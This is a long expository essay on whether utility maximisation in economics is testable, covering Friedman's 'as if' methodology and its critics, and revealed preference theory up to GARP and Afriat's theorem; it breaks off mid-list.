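Bruce Caldwell, the critic of strict falsificationism, replied to Boland in 1983. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, Caldwell accepted that nobody could test the maximisation hypothesis, but gave the simpler reason that economists don't say what people are supposed to be maximising. If economists said that everyone maximises "glitch", nobody could check the claim without knowing what glitch was. Caldwell added that observed inconsistencies would not disprove the hypothesis, because a person's tastes or information might have changed between choices.

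Dasgupta and colleagues reject the point about glitch. They define a maximiser as anyone whose choices all fit a single ranking, whatever the ranking is based on. Someone who ranks options by how much glitch they contain still can't choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is a good defence of consistency, but Caldwell's objection still applies to a theorist who says that people maximise something and refuses to add that it stays the same.

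Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless agree with Boland and Caldwell that the hypothesis is untestable, though for a different reason. In their example, a guest at a party takes an apple when the tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but an orange when it holds one apple and several oranges. Her preference seems to have reversed, unless she thinks it rude to take the last apple. In that case "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options for her, and one ranking covers both choices. An observer can't tell from her choices which features of an option matter to her, and there is no limit to how many might. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can falsify consistency by watching people in uncontrolled surroundings, and they doubt that anyone could ever control the surroundings completely.

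They concede that this is a case of the Duhem–Quine problem, which affects every hypothesis in every science, so it gives us no special reason to complain about utility. An observer can still test whether manners explain the guest's choice. A host could tell her that there are plenty more apples in the kitchen, or let her choose when nobody else is in the room. If she still takes the orange, manners were probably not the reason. A defender may then suggest another hidden feature, and we can test that too. If he keeps suggesting features but never accepts a test of any of them, he is immunising the theory, and we can hold that against him even though no single observation has refuted it.

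### Quiggin's oscillating economist

Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory of rational behaviour unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false. The Australian economist John Quiggin complains that the same economist can hold more than one of these views, depending on who is asking. In *The poverty of rationality* (2011), he writes that the assumption that people maximise their self-interest is "either false or vacuous". He says its defenders alternate between the two readings like the function sin(1/x), which oscillates faster and faster between −1 and 1 as x approaches zero.

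Quiggin was criticising the macroeconomist Stephen Williamson, who had described optimisation as a key principle of modern macroeconomics. When critics object that people behave irrationally, Williamson answers that they have the wrong model and should think harder, since any regular behaviour can be described as rational. Quiggin replies that this makes the principle useless for Williamson's purpose. If all regular behaviour is optimisation, then people in Keynesian, Marxist and Freudian models are optimising too, and a commitment to optimisation gives no reason to prefer Williamson's models to those. In practice, Quiggin says, macroeconomists use "rational" to describe far-sighted egoists who plan their consumption over a lifetime, and fall back on the broad meaning only when challenged.

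Quiggin also argues that any consistent pattern of choice fits some utility function, so economists can't cite the existence of such a function as evidence about how people think, and critics have no reason to object to it.

His dilemma holds for self-interest, but it doesn't cover every rational-actor model. As tomslee, a commenter on his post, pointed out, an economist can build a model on motives taken from psychology and sociology. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton have done this with people's sense of identity. Such a model is neither egoistic nor empty, as long as the economist settles on the motives before looking at the behaviour he wants to explain.

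### Who does the explaining

Hodgson argues that even if the theory does rule something out, it explains very little. If we answer the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road with "to maximise its utility", he says, we learn nothing about chickens or roads. He notes that economists have found downward-sloping demand curves in rats, and that Gordon Tullock has attributed utility functions to organisms from bacteria to bears. Hodgson infers that we can't learn anything distinctive about human beings from a theory that applies so widely.

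The theory's wide range is not in itself a defect, since natural selection also applies to both bacteria and bears. Hodgson has a stronger argument, that most of the theory's predictions come from other assumptions added to it. His 2003 paper describes early models of voting. Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 if her candidate won, and has one chance in a million of casting the deciding vote. Her vote is then worth a cent to her, which is too little to justify the trouble of going to the polls. Some models of this kind predicted that nobody would vote, and were refuted when millions of people did. Theorists kept the theory that people maximise utility, and made the models fit again by assuming that people get utility from the act of voting.

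Physicists are in a similar position, since Newton's laws of motion predict nothing until someone says what forces are acting. But physicists use the same short list of forces for tides, cannonballs and planets. A political scientist who adds a taste for voting has explained something if the same taste predicts, for example, how many people will stay at home when the nearest polling station closes. If he adjusts the taste after each election, he has only recorded the turnout. Similarly, economists who add a concern for fairness to a utility function explain something only if the same concern predicts behaviour in other situations.

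### What Sen thinks the word "preference" hides

Many people would say that they vote because they think they ought to, and would be puzzled to be told they do it to get utility. Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment explains why they might be right to object. Suppose you learn that someone is being tortured. If the knowledge makes you ill and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to make sacrifices to stop it, you are acting from commitment, and may knowingly choose what is worse for you.

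An economist can call any motive a preference and then fit a utility function to any consistent set of choices. Sen accepts this. In what he calls an "enchanted world of definitions", anyone who is consistent appears to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. He objects to economists then using a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is in her interest, how well off she is and what she thinks ought to happen. He wrote that a person who saw no difference among these "must be a bit of a fool".

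Economists lose something practical this way. Suppose a town asks residents to contribute to a park, and a woman who never goes to parks gives $200 because she thinks everyone should do their share. If the council treats her $200 as a measure of how much she will benefit, it will misjudge the park's value. Economists may also get predictions wrong if they assume that all donors simply enjoy giving. A man who gives to famine relief because the pictures upset him could turn off the television instead, but a man who gives out of duty would still feel obliged to give.

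A single ranking also cannot describe a smoker who wishes she didn't enjoy smoking. Sen proposed treating people as ranking the rankings they could have, and *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his view that we need these second-order rankings "to express our moral judgments". In a later essay, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, he went further, arguing that people can reasonably follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others.

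Economists can reply by defining "preference" as everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. Commitment then counts as part of a person's preferences, and the theory of choice does not have to change. But economists who use this definition can no longer assume that people are better off when they get what they choose, and much of the economic case for markets depends on that assumption.

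### Holding tastes fixed

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker of the University of Chicago, is still the best answer to the charge that utility maximisation is empty because it fits any behaviour. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They admitted they could not prove this directly. But an economist who follows the rule cannot say that people eat less beef because they like it less. He has to find a price or an income that changed, and others can check whether it did.

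If tastes are assumed to stay fixed, the theory rules out some behaviour. Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on five loaves of bread at $2 each and ten apples at $1 each. Bread goes up to $3, and someone gives her an extra $5, so that she can still just afford what she bought before. If her tastes have not changed, the theory implies that she will not buy more bread. Suppose she did, and spent her $25 on six loaves and seven apples. That basket would have cost $19 at the old prices, so she could have bought it then and had a dollar left, but she chose five loaves and ten apples. No single ranking under which she always wants more of something would produce both purchases.

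Restricting the theory in this way has several drawbacks. The obvious one is that tastes do change, so the restricted theory will sometimes be false. Stigler and Becker explained apparent changes in taste as changes in price. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of each concert, so an hour's enjoyment costs her less than it costs a beginner. She goes to more concerts because enjoyment has become cheaper for her, although her underlying taste for it hasn't changed. But nobody can observe the price of enjoyment, so an economist who infers a fall in it from the number of concerts she attends is as free to explain any behaviour as one who infers a change in taste. The theory of rational addiction is easier to test because it ties the addict's behaviour to the price of cigarettes, which anyone can look up.

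Hodgson objects that Becker's later work treats people as if they were born with fixed underlying preferences and spent their lives discovering them. This fits badly with neuroscientists' finding that much of the brain develops after birth in response to a person's surroundings. Taken literally, the assumption is probably false. A weaker assumption, that tastes change slowly, is enough for an economist predicting how a tax will affect bread sales next month. But it doesn't explain how upbringing, advertising or a change of religion alters what people want, which is among the things critics hoped a theory of behaviour would explain.

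Hudík argues that the theory can be tested even though tastes change, because economists use it to explain how large numbers of people respond to changes in prices and incomes, rather than why one person bought one loaf. One shopper may happen to want more bread in the week its price rises, but thousands of shoppers are unlikely to do so at once. If the price of bread went up and the same number of customers bought more of it, Hudík would count the theory as falsified. He makes one exception, for cases where a staple takes up so much of poor people's budgets that a higher price forces them to give up better food and eat more of the staple.

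This makes the theory testable, but we learn little about rationality from the test. Becker himself had shown in 1962 that sales would usually fall when the price rose even if nobody was maximising utility. Suppose shoppers with $20 each divide it between bread and apples at random. On average they spend $10 on bread, which buys five loaves at $2 but only three and a third at $3. We should therefore expect total sales to fall whether shoppers are rational or choose at random. To tell the two apart, economists have to follow the same buyers through several price changes and check whether their purchases satisfy a condition such as the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which real buyers can fail.

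## Whether false assumptions matter if predictions succeed

The Chicago economist Milton Friedman argued that the theory of choice does not depend on following the same buyers through several price changes, which is slow work. In his view, the only relevant test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts the kind of events economists built it to explain. If the theory of demand correctly predicts bread sales, it doesn't matter whether any shopper has a consistent ranking.

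Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, responded to economists who had asked business people how they made decisions. Many owners said they set prices by adding a margin to their average cost. Richard Lester, one of the critics, thought it "utterly impractical" for the manager of a complicated plant to work out what each extra unit of labour or material would cost and bring in. Friedman compared such surveys to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

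### Behaving "as if"

An object dropped in a vacuum falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32, so it takes two seconds to fall 64 feet. Air at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, and we might ask whether that is close enough to zero, the pressure in a vacuum, for the formula to work. Friedman thought the question foolish until we say what we are dropping. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. It also works badly for a ball dropped from a plane at 30,000 feet, although the air is much thinner there. Someone who judged the formula by how closely the air resembled a vacuum would wrongly trust it more for the ball dropped from the plane than for the one dropped from the roof.

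Friedman then imagined predicting where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf knows the laws of optics, works out where it would get the most sunlight, and moves there. We would correctly expect more leaves on the south side, unless something shades that side. Similarly, we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he measures the angles by eye and solves the equations of motion before he strikes the ball. He may say that he just figures it out, but we trust the prediction because he would not be an expert if his shots were much worse than the ones we calculated.

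Friedman argues that business owners behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to costs as to revenue. He compares them to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the mathematics of each shot. In his view, what an owner says about her methods doesn't test this theory, just as a billiard player's saying that he rubs a rabbit's foot doesn't test the theory about his shots.

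### Survival without calculation

Friedman also gave a reason to expect owners to behave this way even if they never calculate. A firm may make its decisions by habit, chance or anything else, but if it happens to do what a profit maximiser would do, it will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will lose money until it closes, unless someone outside keeps paying its bills. He called this process "natural selection".

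Suppose three bakeries set prices by habit, adding 40, 60 and 100 per cent to their costs. If a 60 per cent markup is the most profitable, the bakery that uses it can open new branches while the others struggle. After some years, most of the bread in town will carry that markup, and an economist who assumes that bakers maximise profit will predict the price of bread fairly well.

The argument from competition has limits. If a margin of 75 per cent would have been better but nobody tried it, competition cannot select it. If the price of flour doubles and the best margin changes, a baker who calculates will adjust at once, but one who follows a habit will carry on until losses force her to change or close. The argument hardly applies to consumers, because a shopper whose preferences are circular may waste some money but will not go out of business.

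Herbert Simon went further in a short comment from 1963, reprinted in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007). He pointed out that nobody had observed whether firms were at their most profitable position, and that an outside observer could no more work out that position than the firm could. Nobody could therefore check that the surviving firms were the ones maximising profit. This is a good objection to treating survival as proof of profit maximisation. It seems too strong as an objection to every test of profit maximisation, since we can predict whether a bakery will hire or fire when wages change without knowing its ideal number of staff.

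Friedman put more weight on the theory's record. He wrote that economists had applied profit maximisation to countless problems and that the facts had repeatedly failed to contradict it. He admitted that this evidence was "extremely hard to document", which is awkward in an essay arguing that theories should be judged by their predictions. The Finnish philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, notes a similar gap in Friedman's attack on Edward Chamberlin's theory of competition between differentiated products. Friedman complained that economists had adopted the theory because its assumptions looked more realistic, but he did not show that it predicted worse.

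### Incomplete, idealised and false

Friedman's most provocative claim was that, in general, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Whether this is sensible depends on what "unrealistic" means, and he used the word in several ways.

"Unrealistic" can mean incomplete. A full description of the wheat market would include the colour of every trader's eyes, and no one minds if an economist leaves that out. The omission makes no false claim about the traders' eyes, so in Mäki's terms the account violates "the whole truth" but need not violate "nothing but the truth".

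"Unrealistic" can also mean idealised, where an assumption sets something at an extreme that real cases only approach, such as zero air pressure or a good that buyers can divide into any amount. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, the philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) argues that Friedman conflated several uses of such assumptions. Someone who ignores air resistance may mean that it has a negligible effect on a falling ball, which can be true even when air is present. She may mean that her theory applies only where there is no air. Or she may be simplifying the problem for now, as an astronomer might work out one planet's path around the sun before adding the pull of the other planets. Hoyningen-Huene also favours an idealising reading of Friedman, and traces it to the German sociologist Max Weber, who studied society through deliberately simplified "ideal types".

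Finally, an assumption can be false about how something comes about, as when we suppose that leaves solve problems in optics.

Friedman favoured unrealistic assumptions because he thought an important theory "explains" much by little, picking out a few crucial facts from a mass of detail. That is a good reason to leave things out. It also justifies an idealisation if the distortion is small enough for the purpose. Simon's principle for these cases is that conclusions drawn from ideal conditions will be roughly correct if real conditions are close enough to the ideal ones. But Friedman's reason does not show that falsehood itself improves a theory. If it did, Mäki observes, physicists could improve their theory by assuming infinite air pressure, and economists theirs by assuming that owners try to maximise their losses.

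In more careful passages, Friedman asked only whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand". By that standard, saying that real people are more complicated than the rational-actor model is a weak criticism. A better one is that people choose by a different process, and that this changes what they do. An economist cannot answer this criticism by saying that all models are false, a defence the economist Paul Romer has attacked.

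### Samuelson's F-twist

Samuelson called Friedman's doctrine the "F-twist" and objected to it on logical grounds. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a series of blog posts, sets out his argument roughly as follows. A theory's consequences are everything that follows from its assumptions. Any statement follows from itself, so the assumptions are also among the consequences. If economists check some of the consequences and find that they are true, they have supported only that part of the theory. If an assumption is false, then at least one consequence is false as well, and the theory is wrong whether or not economists were interested in that part of it.

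Simon's comment shows what this means for the theory of the firm:

- X: Owners want to maximise profit.
- Y: Owners can work out how to do it, and they do.
- Z: Prices and quantities are the ones that maximise firms' profits.

The standard theory of the firm assumes that businesspeople want to maximize profits, and that they can and do make the calculations needed to do so. Together, these assumptions are meant to explain why prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize firms' profits. But finding prices and quantities at those levels does not show that the assumptions are true, since habit and selection might also produce them. Herbert Simon thought that economists already had plenty of evidence about whether businesspeople make these calculations, and that the vast weight of it was against the assumption.

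A defender of Friedman can reply that Friedman never asserted Y, only that firms behave as if Y were true, so the falsity of Y does not refute him. This answers Samuelson's objection but leaves Friedman's theory with little besides Z. Friedman can no longer explain why Z holds, which the economist Stanley Wong thought a theory should do. He also has less reason to trust new predictions derived from X and Y, such as who would end up paying an untried tax.

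Mäki adds that economists never test an assumption "directly". To test whether preferences are transitive, they work out what someone with transitive preferences would choose, offer people the options, and see what they choose. This is also a test by prediction, so Friedman can object only that it uses the wrong data. For him, facts about markets count for or against a theory of markets, while experiments on individuals count only as indirect evidence, to the extent that individuals and markets behave alike.

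### Opening the bonnet

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, first published in 1992, Hausman (2012) accepts for the sake of argument Friedman's goal that a theory should only make correct predictions about markets. He argues that even then, a theory's past predictions about markets are not the only evidence worth having.

He compares assessing a theory to buying a used car. The buyer cares only that the car will run safely, cheaply and comfortably, and a test drive is evidence that it will. But the drive lasts twenty minutes and she wants to use the car for years, so she would be wise to have a mechanic look at the engine. Some faults won't matter to her. If she lives in Alaska, she can ignore a broken air conditioner, and an economist studying the grain market can likewise ignore the fact that grain isn't infinitely divisible. The longer the car has run without trouble, the less she needs the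 mechanic. She needs him most if the car breaks down or if she plans to drive it somewhere very different.

Friedman's own examples support Hausman. Friedman expected economists to predict the effect of a cigarette tax fairly well by treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the price of an identical product. The same assumption would have misled them about price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the companies made many more. Friedman suggested that each company wanted to protect its brand and market share, and he said that economists would "doubtless" have foreseen the problem. If so, they would have relied on knowledge of the companies that the model left out.

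The example of the leaves shows the same thing. If a new building shades the south side of a tree, leaves that could move would be on the other side by evening. Real leaves stay where they are, and the tree fills out on its sunny side over several seasons. We know how long to wait because we know how trees grow, which the "as if" theory replaces with the fiction that leaves move.

Hausman's argument implies that evidence about individual choice is relevant to a model, particularly when economists use the model to predict the effects of an untried policy, but that they need not drop a model just because one of its assumptions is false.

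### Postulates that need no test

Some economists before Friedman defended their assumptions without relying on predictions. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), held that the main postulates of economics are so familiar from everyday life that we recognise them as true once someone states them. The most important is that people can rank the things they want. Robbins thought we know this from our own experience and need no controlled experiment to establish it.

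In *Human Action* (1949), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises based economics on the axiom that people act, meaning that they have ends and use means to pursue them. According to Mises Daily, a publication devoted to his school, Mises followed Kant in treating the axiom as a law of thought. His follower Murray Rothbard wrote in 1957 that whether we call the axiom a priori (known independently of experience) or empirical depends on our wider philosophy. Samuelson pointed "the finger of scorn" at economists who still reasoned this way.

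Mises's axiom that people use means to pursue ends is hard to deny, since a critic who writes an article against it is doing just that. But it is true of a diner whatever she tips, so it amounts to utility maximisation with no restrictions on preferences. Mises accepted this, and considered the phrase "rational action" redundant. He also denied that circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, show inconsistency, since the person may have changed her mind between them.

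A follower of Mises has to add ordinary facts to his axiom to predict anything. If a hospital raises its hourly pay, the axiom doesn't imply that a nurse will work longer. She may want the extra money, or she may decide that she can now afford more time at home. Only evidence about nurses can settle which is more common, and that evidence is as fallible as any other. No observation would count as a failure of the axiom itself, so Mises could be wrong only if his reasoning were flawed.

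Robbins's claim that people rank everything they might want was more open to refutation. If everyday experience can support the claim, it can also count against it, as the choice between the pyramids and the giant panda does.

### Hausman's inexact science

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that economists could start from well-established facts about human motives, work out what they imply, and compare the result with experience. He did not expect an exact match, because motives other than the desire for wealth also affect what people do. He compared such sciences to the study of tides. Astronomers know how the moon and sun pull on the sea, but wind and the shape of the sea floor alter the height of the water in a particular harbour.

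As Hausman (2023) recounts in *Methodological Revolution*, Hutchison, Samuelson and Friedman all considered Mill's method insufficiently empirical. Hausman thinks they were too hard on it. In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (2nd ed., 2023), he treats many basic principles of economics as inexact laws, or statements of tendencies, that hold other things being equal. "People prefer more money to less" may well be true as a claim about what people tend to do when nothing interferes, though it is false if it means that nobody ever gives money away. The diner's tip doesn't contradict the claim about tendencies if courtesy interfered.

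Because "other things" may cover anything, economists need independent evidence of what interfered, as Le Verrier did for his planet. On this view, a principle fails if its exceptions accumulate and nobody can find their causes, or if allowing for the known causes does not make predictions more accurate. It also fails, at least over part of its range, if the exceptions follow a pattern that another theory predicts better.

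Hausman thinks economists have often been entitled to blame interference when a prediction about a market fails, because many other factors affect markets. But he recognizes that they learn very little from the failure when they do so, and he therefore welcomes the growth of experiments. He does not defend the older insistence that every acceptable theory in economics must have the same form and cover the whole economy, and he thinks its influence is fading.

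### Ross's agent without a person

For Hausman, the principles of choice are still about people. The philosopher and economist Don Ross disagrees in *The Economic Agent* (2012). He accepts that Jevons's pleasure-seeking agent was human, but argues that the agent was no longer human once economists had replaced pleasure with rankings. On Ross's account, an agent in modern economics is a "reference point" to which an economist attaches a utility function, and it need not correspond to one human body.

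Ross thinks that critics who want economists to replace agents with people are making a demand that no one makes of other sciences. Nobody tells physicists to stop modelling fields and go back to generalising about rocks and tables. Ross also compares the word "agent" to "income". Economists define a worker's income as the most she could have spent over the year without ending it poorer than she began. This differs from the figure on her payslip, but nobody would tell economists to drop the concept for that reason.

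He supports his reading with Samuelson's theory of demand, which starts from buyers' combined purchases at various prices. If those purchases have certain testable properties, an economist can describe them with a utility function without having to ask whether psychology, custom or something else keeps the pattern stable.

A group can fail to behave like an agent even when each of its members does. Suppose three flatmates vote on dinner. Ana ranks curry above pizza and pizza above soup, Ben ranks pizza above soup and soup above curry, and Cleo ranks soup above curry and curry above pizza. Each has a transitive ranking, but by two votes to one the household prefers curry to pizza, pizza to soup, and soup to curry, so no utility function fits its preferences. A group can also behave like an agent when its members don't. Becker's random shoppers produced orderly demand in 1962, and computer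 traders without intelligence later did the same.

An experiment showing that individuals choose inconsistently is therefore not enough to refute a theory of markets as Ross understands it. The theory would fail if total purchases lacked the properties that a utility function requires. Ross also allows that the concept of an agent could prove unhelpful. Economists would have reason to conclude this if models without utility functions predicted markets better. But economists who defend the model in this way can't then treat the agent's utility as a measure of human welfare. If the function describes a market and not any person in it, a higher value does not show that anyone is better off.

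## Testing consistency with prices and purchases

Samuelson's theory of demand, which Ross used to support his account of the agent, began as an attempt to do without utility altogether. In 1938 Samuelson wrote that once economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour became circular. Sen later made a similar complaint about preferences. Theorists such as Hicks and Allen worked with rankings instead, but they still assumed that the more rolls a buyer has, the fewer apples she will give up for another roll. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it led to plausible demand curves. He thought even the newest work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

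He proposed to start from prices, incomes and quantities bought, which an economist can record. Wong quotes his claim that three postulates were enough. First, at given prices and income, a buyer takes one definite basket of goods. Second, she takes the same basket if all prices and her income double. Third, if she takes basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B, she never takes B when she could have afforded A. Samuelson soon noticed that the third postulate, which economists now call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, implies the other two. Anyone who has the buyer's receipts can check it.

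### Two shopping trips

Suppose a buyer spends $10 on apples and rolls on each of two trips. On Monday apples cost $1 and rolls cost $2, and she buys two apples and four rolls. By Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys four apples and two rolls.

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 rolls | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| 4 apples, 2 rolls | $8 | $10 (bought) |

Economists infer that a buyer ranks the basket she chose at least as high as any other she could have afforded. On Monday she could have bought Friday's basket and had $2 left for more apples or rolls. If she prefers more to less, she must therefore rank Monday's basket strictly above Friday's. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Friday implies the opposite ranking. She can't consistently rank each basket above the other, so she has violated the Weak Axiom.

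If she had bought six apples and two rolls on Monday, and two apples and six rolls on Friday, she would have passed. Each of those baskets would have cost $14 on the other day, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other, and we can't tell which she prefers.

The assumption that she prefers more to less is essential. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some restriction on tastes, utility maximisation has no testable consequences. A person who is indifferent among all baskets might buy anything, so her ranking fits every possible set of receipts. Economists can rule out such indifference with a fairly weak assumption called local non-satiation, which means that for any basket, the buyer prefers some other basket that is only slightly different.

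The economist also needs the usual auxiliary assumptions. The buyer might have had guests on Friday who liked apples, or put some of Monday's rolls in the freezer. Goods sold only in whole units cause a less obvious problem. Suppose someone likes two concerts equally and has no use for an extra $5. In May she buys a ticket to the first for $50 when the second costs $45. In June the prices are reversed, and she buys a ticket to the second. Her choices violate the Weak Axiom, although she took a top-ranked option both times. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a proof that this problem disappears if she can also buy some good in any amount, even one the economist doesn't observe. She would then have bought the cheaper ticket and spent the difference on that good.

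### Circles of three or more

The Weak Axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss a cycle of preferences among three or more baskets. Suppose a shopper has $7 a week for apples, rolls and cheese. Each week one of the three is on sale at $1 a unit and the other two cost $3 a unit.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 (rolls on sale) | Cost in week 2 (cheese on sale) | Cost in week 3 (apples on sale) |
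|---|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 1 roll | $7 (bought) | $9 | $5 |
| 2 rolls, 1 cheese | $5 | $7 (bought) | $9 |
| 1 apple, 2 cheeses | $9 | $5 | $7 (bought) |

In week 1 she turned down the basket she would buy in week 2, which was cheaper. In week 2 she turned down the basket she would buy in week 3, and in week 3 she turned down the one she had bought in week 1. Any two of these purchases are consistent, because she could afford both baskets in only one of the two weeks. But the three together form a cycle, which no stable ranking with more preferred to less can produce.

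The Dutch-born economist Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the Strong Axiom, which rules out circles of any length. He and Samuelson assumed that an economist knows what a buyer would take at every possible combination of prices and income. The economist Sydney Afriat started in 1967 from what economists really have, a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian later gave Afriat's condition the name it has now, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP:

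- Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the buyer took A when B cost no more.
- It is strictly revealed preferred if she took A when B cost less.
- The purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from A to B, B is not strictly revealed preferred to A.

Unlike the Strong Axiom, GARP allows ties. A buyer who chooses different baskets on two days with identical prices and income violates the Strong Axiom but not GARP, because she may like both baskets equally.

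### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a stable utility function and prefers more to less will satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. His proof uses a set of inequalities, one for each ordered pair of shopping trips s and t:

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ), where every λₜ is greater than zero

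- xₜ is the basket the buyer took on trip t, and pₜ is the list of prices she faced.
- pₜ·xₛ is what the basket from trip s would have cost on trip t. To find it, multiply each quantity by its price on trip t and add up the results.
- Uₜ is a number for the utility of the basket she took on trip t.
- λₜ is the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought her on trip t, which economists call the marginal utility of income.

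Nobody observes U or λ. The economist asks whether any numbers satisfy all the inequalities at once, and a computer can answer this quickly.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, show where the inequalities come from. Suppose the buyer's utility function is concave, which means roughly that she gains less and less as she gets more. If we estimate her gain from switching to a different basket using the rate at which each good was adding to her utility on trip t, the estimate is never too low. If she had chosen the best basket she could afford, each good's rate was its price times the same number, λₜ, since otherwise she could have done better by moving a dollar from one good to another. Her gain from switching is therefore at most λₜ times the difference in cost.

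For the buyer who failed on Monday and Friday, the inequalities are:

- U(Friday) ≤ U(Monday) − 2λ(Monday)
- U(Monday) ≤ U(Friday) − 2λ(Friday)

Each of these says that one basket has less utility than the other, so they can't both hold.

For the buyer who passed, each basket would have cost $4 more on the other day, so the −2 in each line becomes +4. We can set both U's to 10 and both λ's to 1. To find her utility from any basket by Afriat's method, we put that basket in place of xₛ, work out the right-hand side of the inequality for each trip, and take the smaller result. For a apples and r rolls, her utility is the smaller of a + 2r and 2a + r. On Monday, a basket cost a + 2r dollars, so with $10 she could not have reached a utility above 10, and six apples and two rolls gave her exactly that. The same holds for Friday. Many other functions would fit her purchases equally well, so we still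 don't know what she really likes.

Scholars disagree about whether these results vindicated Samuelson. He recalled thinking that the Weak Axiom could take economists "almost all the way" to new foundations for utility theory, and he regarded Houthakker's result as the completion of his programme. Vienneau (2009) reports that Wong considered it a defeat. Samuelson had set out in 1938 to replace utility theory, and his replacement had exactly the same consequences. Wong seems right about the original aim. If two theories make the same predictions about every purchase, dropping the word "utility" adds no observable content.

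The equivalence does show, though, that utility theory is testable. It identifies everything that the theory, with more preferred to less, implies about a list of purchases, and a buyer can violate these implications. Hands observes in *The Road to Rationalization* that economists twice revised their theory of choice to make it more empirical but never agreed on what its empirical content was. Hands (2014) adds in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that "revealed preference" covers several sharply different theories. Economists who treat preferences as mental states and those who treat them as patterns of choice can nevertheless run the same test on the same purchases.

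### Assumptions that finite data cannot refute

GARP cannot test every part of utility theory. According to Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated ranking fits a list of purchases, then so does a continuous, concave utility function. So if we accept the rest of the theory, no list of purchases at fixed prices could refute continuity or concavity. The untestable assumptions include the one about apples and rolls that Samuelson had asked for a reason to believe. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that part of what concavity implies becomes testable when prices depend on how much a shopper buys, as with bulk discounts.

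Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2014) generalise this idea in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*. They define a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that no data could distinguish from it, and prove that this content always consists of statements that certain observations never occur together. Transitivity is such a statement. It rules out certain combinations of three comparisons, so three observations are enough to refute it.

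If someone has a ranking, finite data can't refute the further claim that a utility function represents it. A 2010 working paper by the same three economists gives the example of a buyer who always prefers the basket with more apples, however small the difference, and considers rolls only to break a tie. If she can buy any fraction of an apple, her ranking has too many separate steps for any utility function to represent with real numbers. But an economist who has seen a finite number of her choices can always fit a utility function to them by giving apples a large enough weight.

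Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, proves a similar result for a technical axiom that economists use to guarantee a utility function when there are infinitely many options. The axiom requires a list of options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever someone prefers one option to another, something on the list ranks between them or level with one of them. Observations involve only finitely many options. Dale shows that if they fit some ranking that satisfies the theory's other axioms, they also fit one whose options can all be numbered in this way, which satisfies this axiom too because the list can include every option. The economist Itzhak Gilboa had already argued that, since the axiom is unfalsifiable, it doesn't restrict the theory, and economists accept it only so that they can use convenient mathematics.

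Completeness is harder to classify. Dale counts it among the axioms that observations can refute, but Chambers and colleagues show that this depends on what we can observe. To refute it, we would have to observe that someone ranks neither of two options at least as high as the other. A buyer who can't compare two baskets still buys one of them, and we can't tell from her receipt that she couldn't compare them. Chambers and colleagues note that, likewise, nobody could refute "all swans are white" if we couldn't observe that a swan wasn't white.

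Two assumptions can also have consequences together that neither has alone. Chambers and colleagues show that this happens only when at least one of the assumptions goes beyond what data could refute. The test of purchases depends on such a combination. Assuming only that a buyer has one stable ranking doesn't rule out any purchase, because she may be indifferent to everything. Assuming only that she always wants more requires her to spend all her money, but she can spend it on anything because her ranking may change every day. Her behaviour on Monday and Friday counts against the theory only when we assume both. If her purchases fail the test, we therefore can't tell which assumption was false, which is the Duhem–Quine problem again.

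Some theories that drop the single ranking are testable too. Several behavioural economists describe a person as a group of "selves" with conflicting rankings. If three selves ranked curry, pizza and soup as the three flatmates did, and settled each choice by majority vote, their owner would choose in a circle. Her choices would refute the claim that she has one ranking but fit the theory of three selves. It might look as though such a theory could explain anything, since we would have to search through every possible set of inner rankings to refute it. Chambers and colleagues prove otherwise, provided that:

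- the number of selves is fixed in advance;
- the rule for combining their rankings treats all options alike;
- the result for any two options depends only on how the selves rank those two;
- we can observe the absence of a preference as well as its presence.

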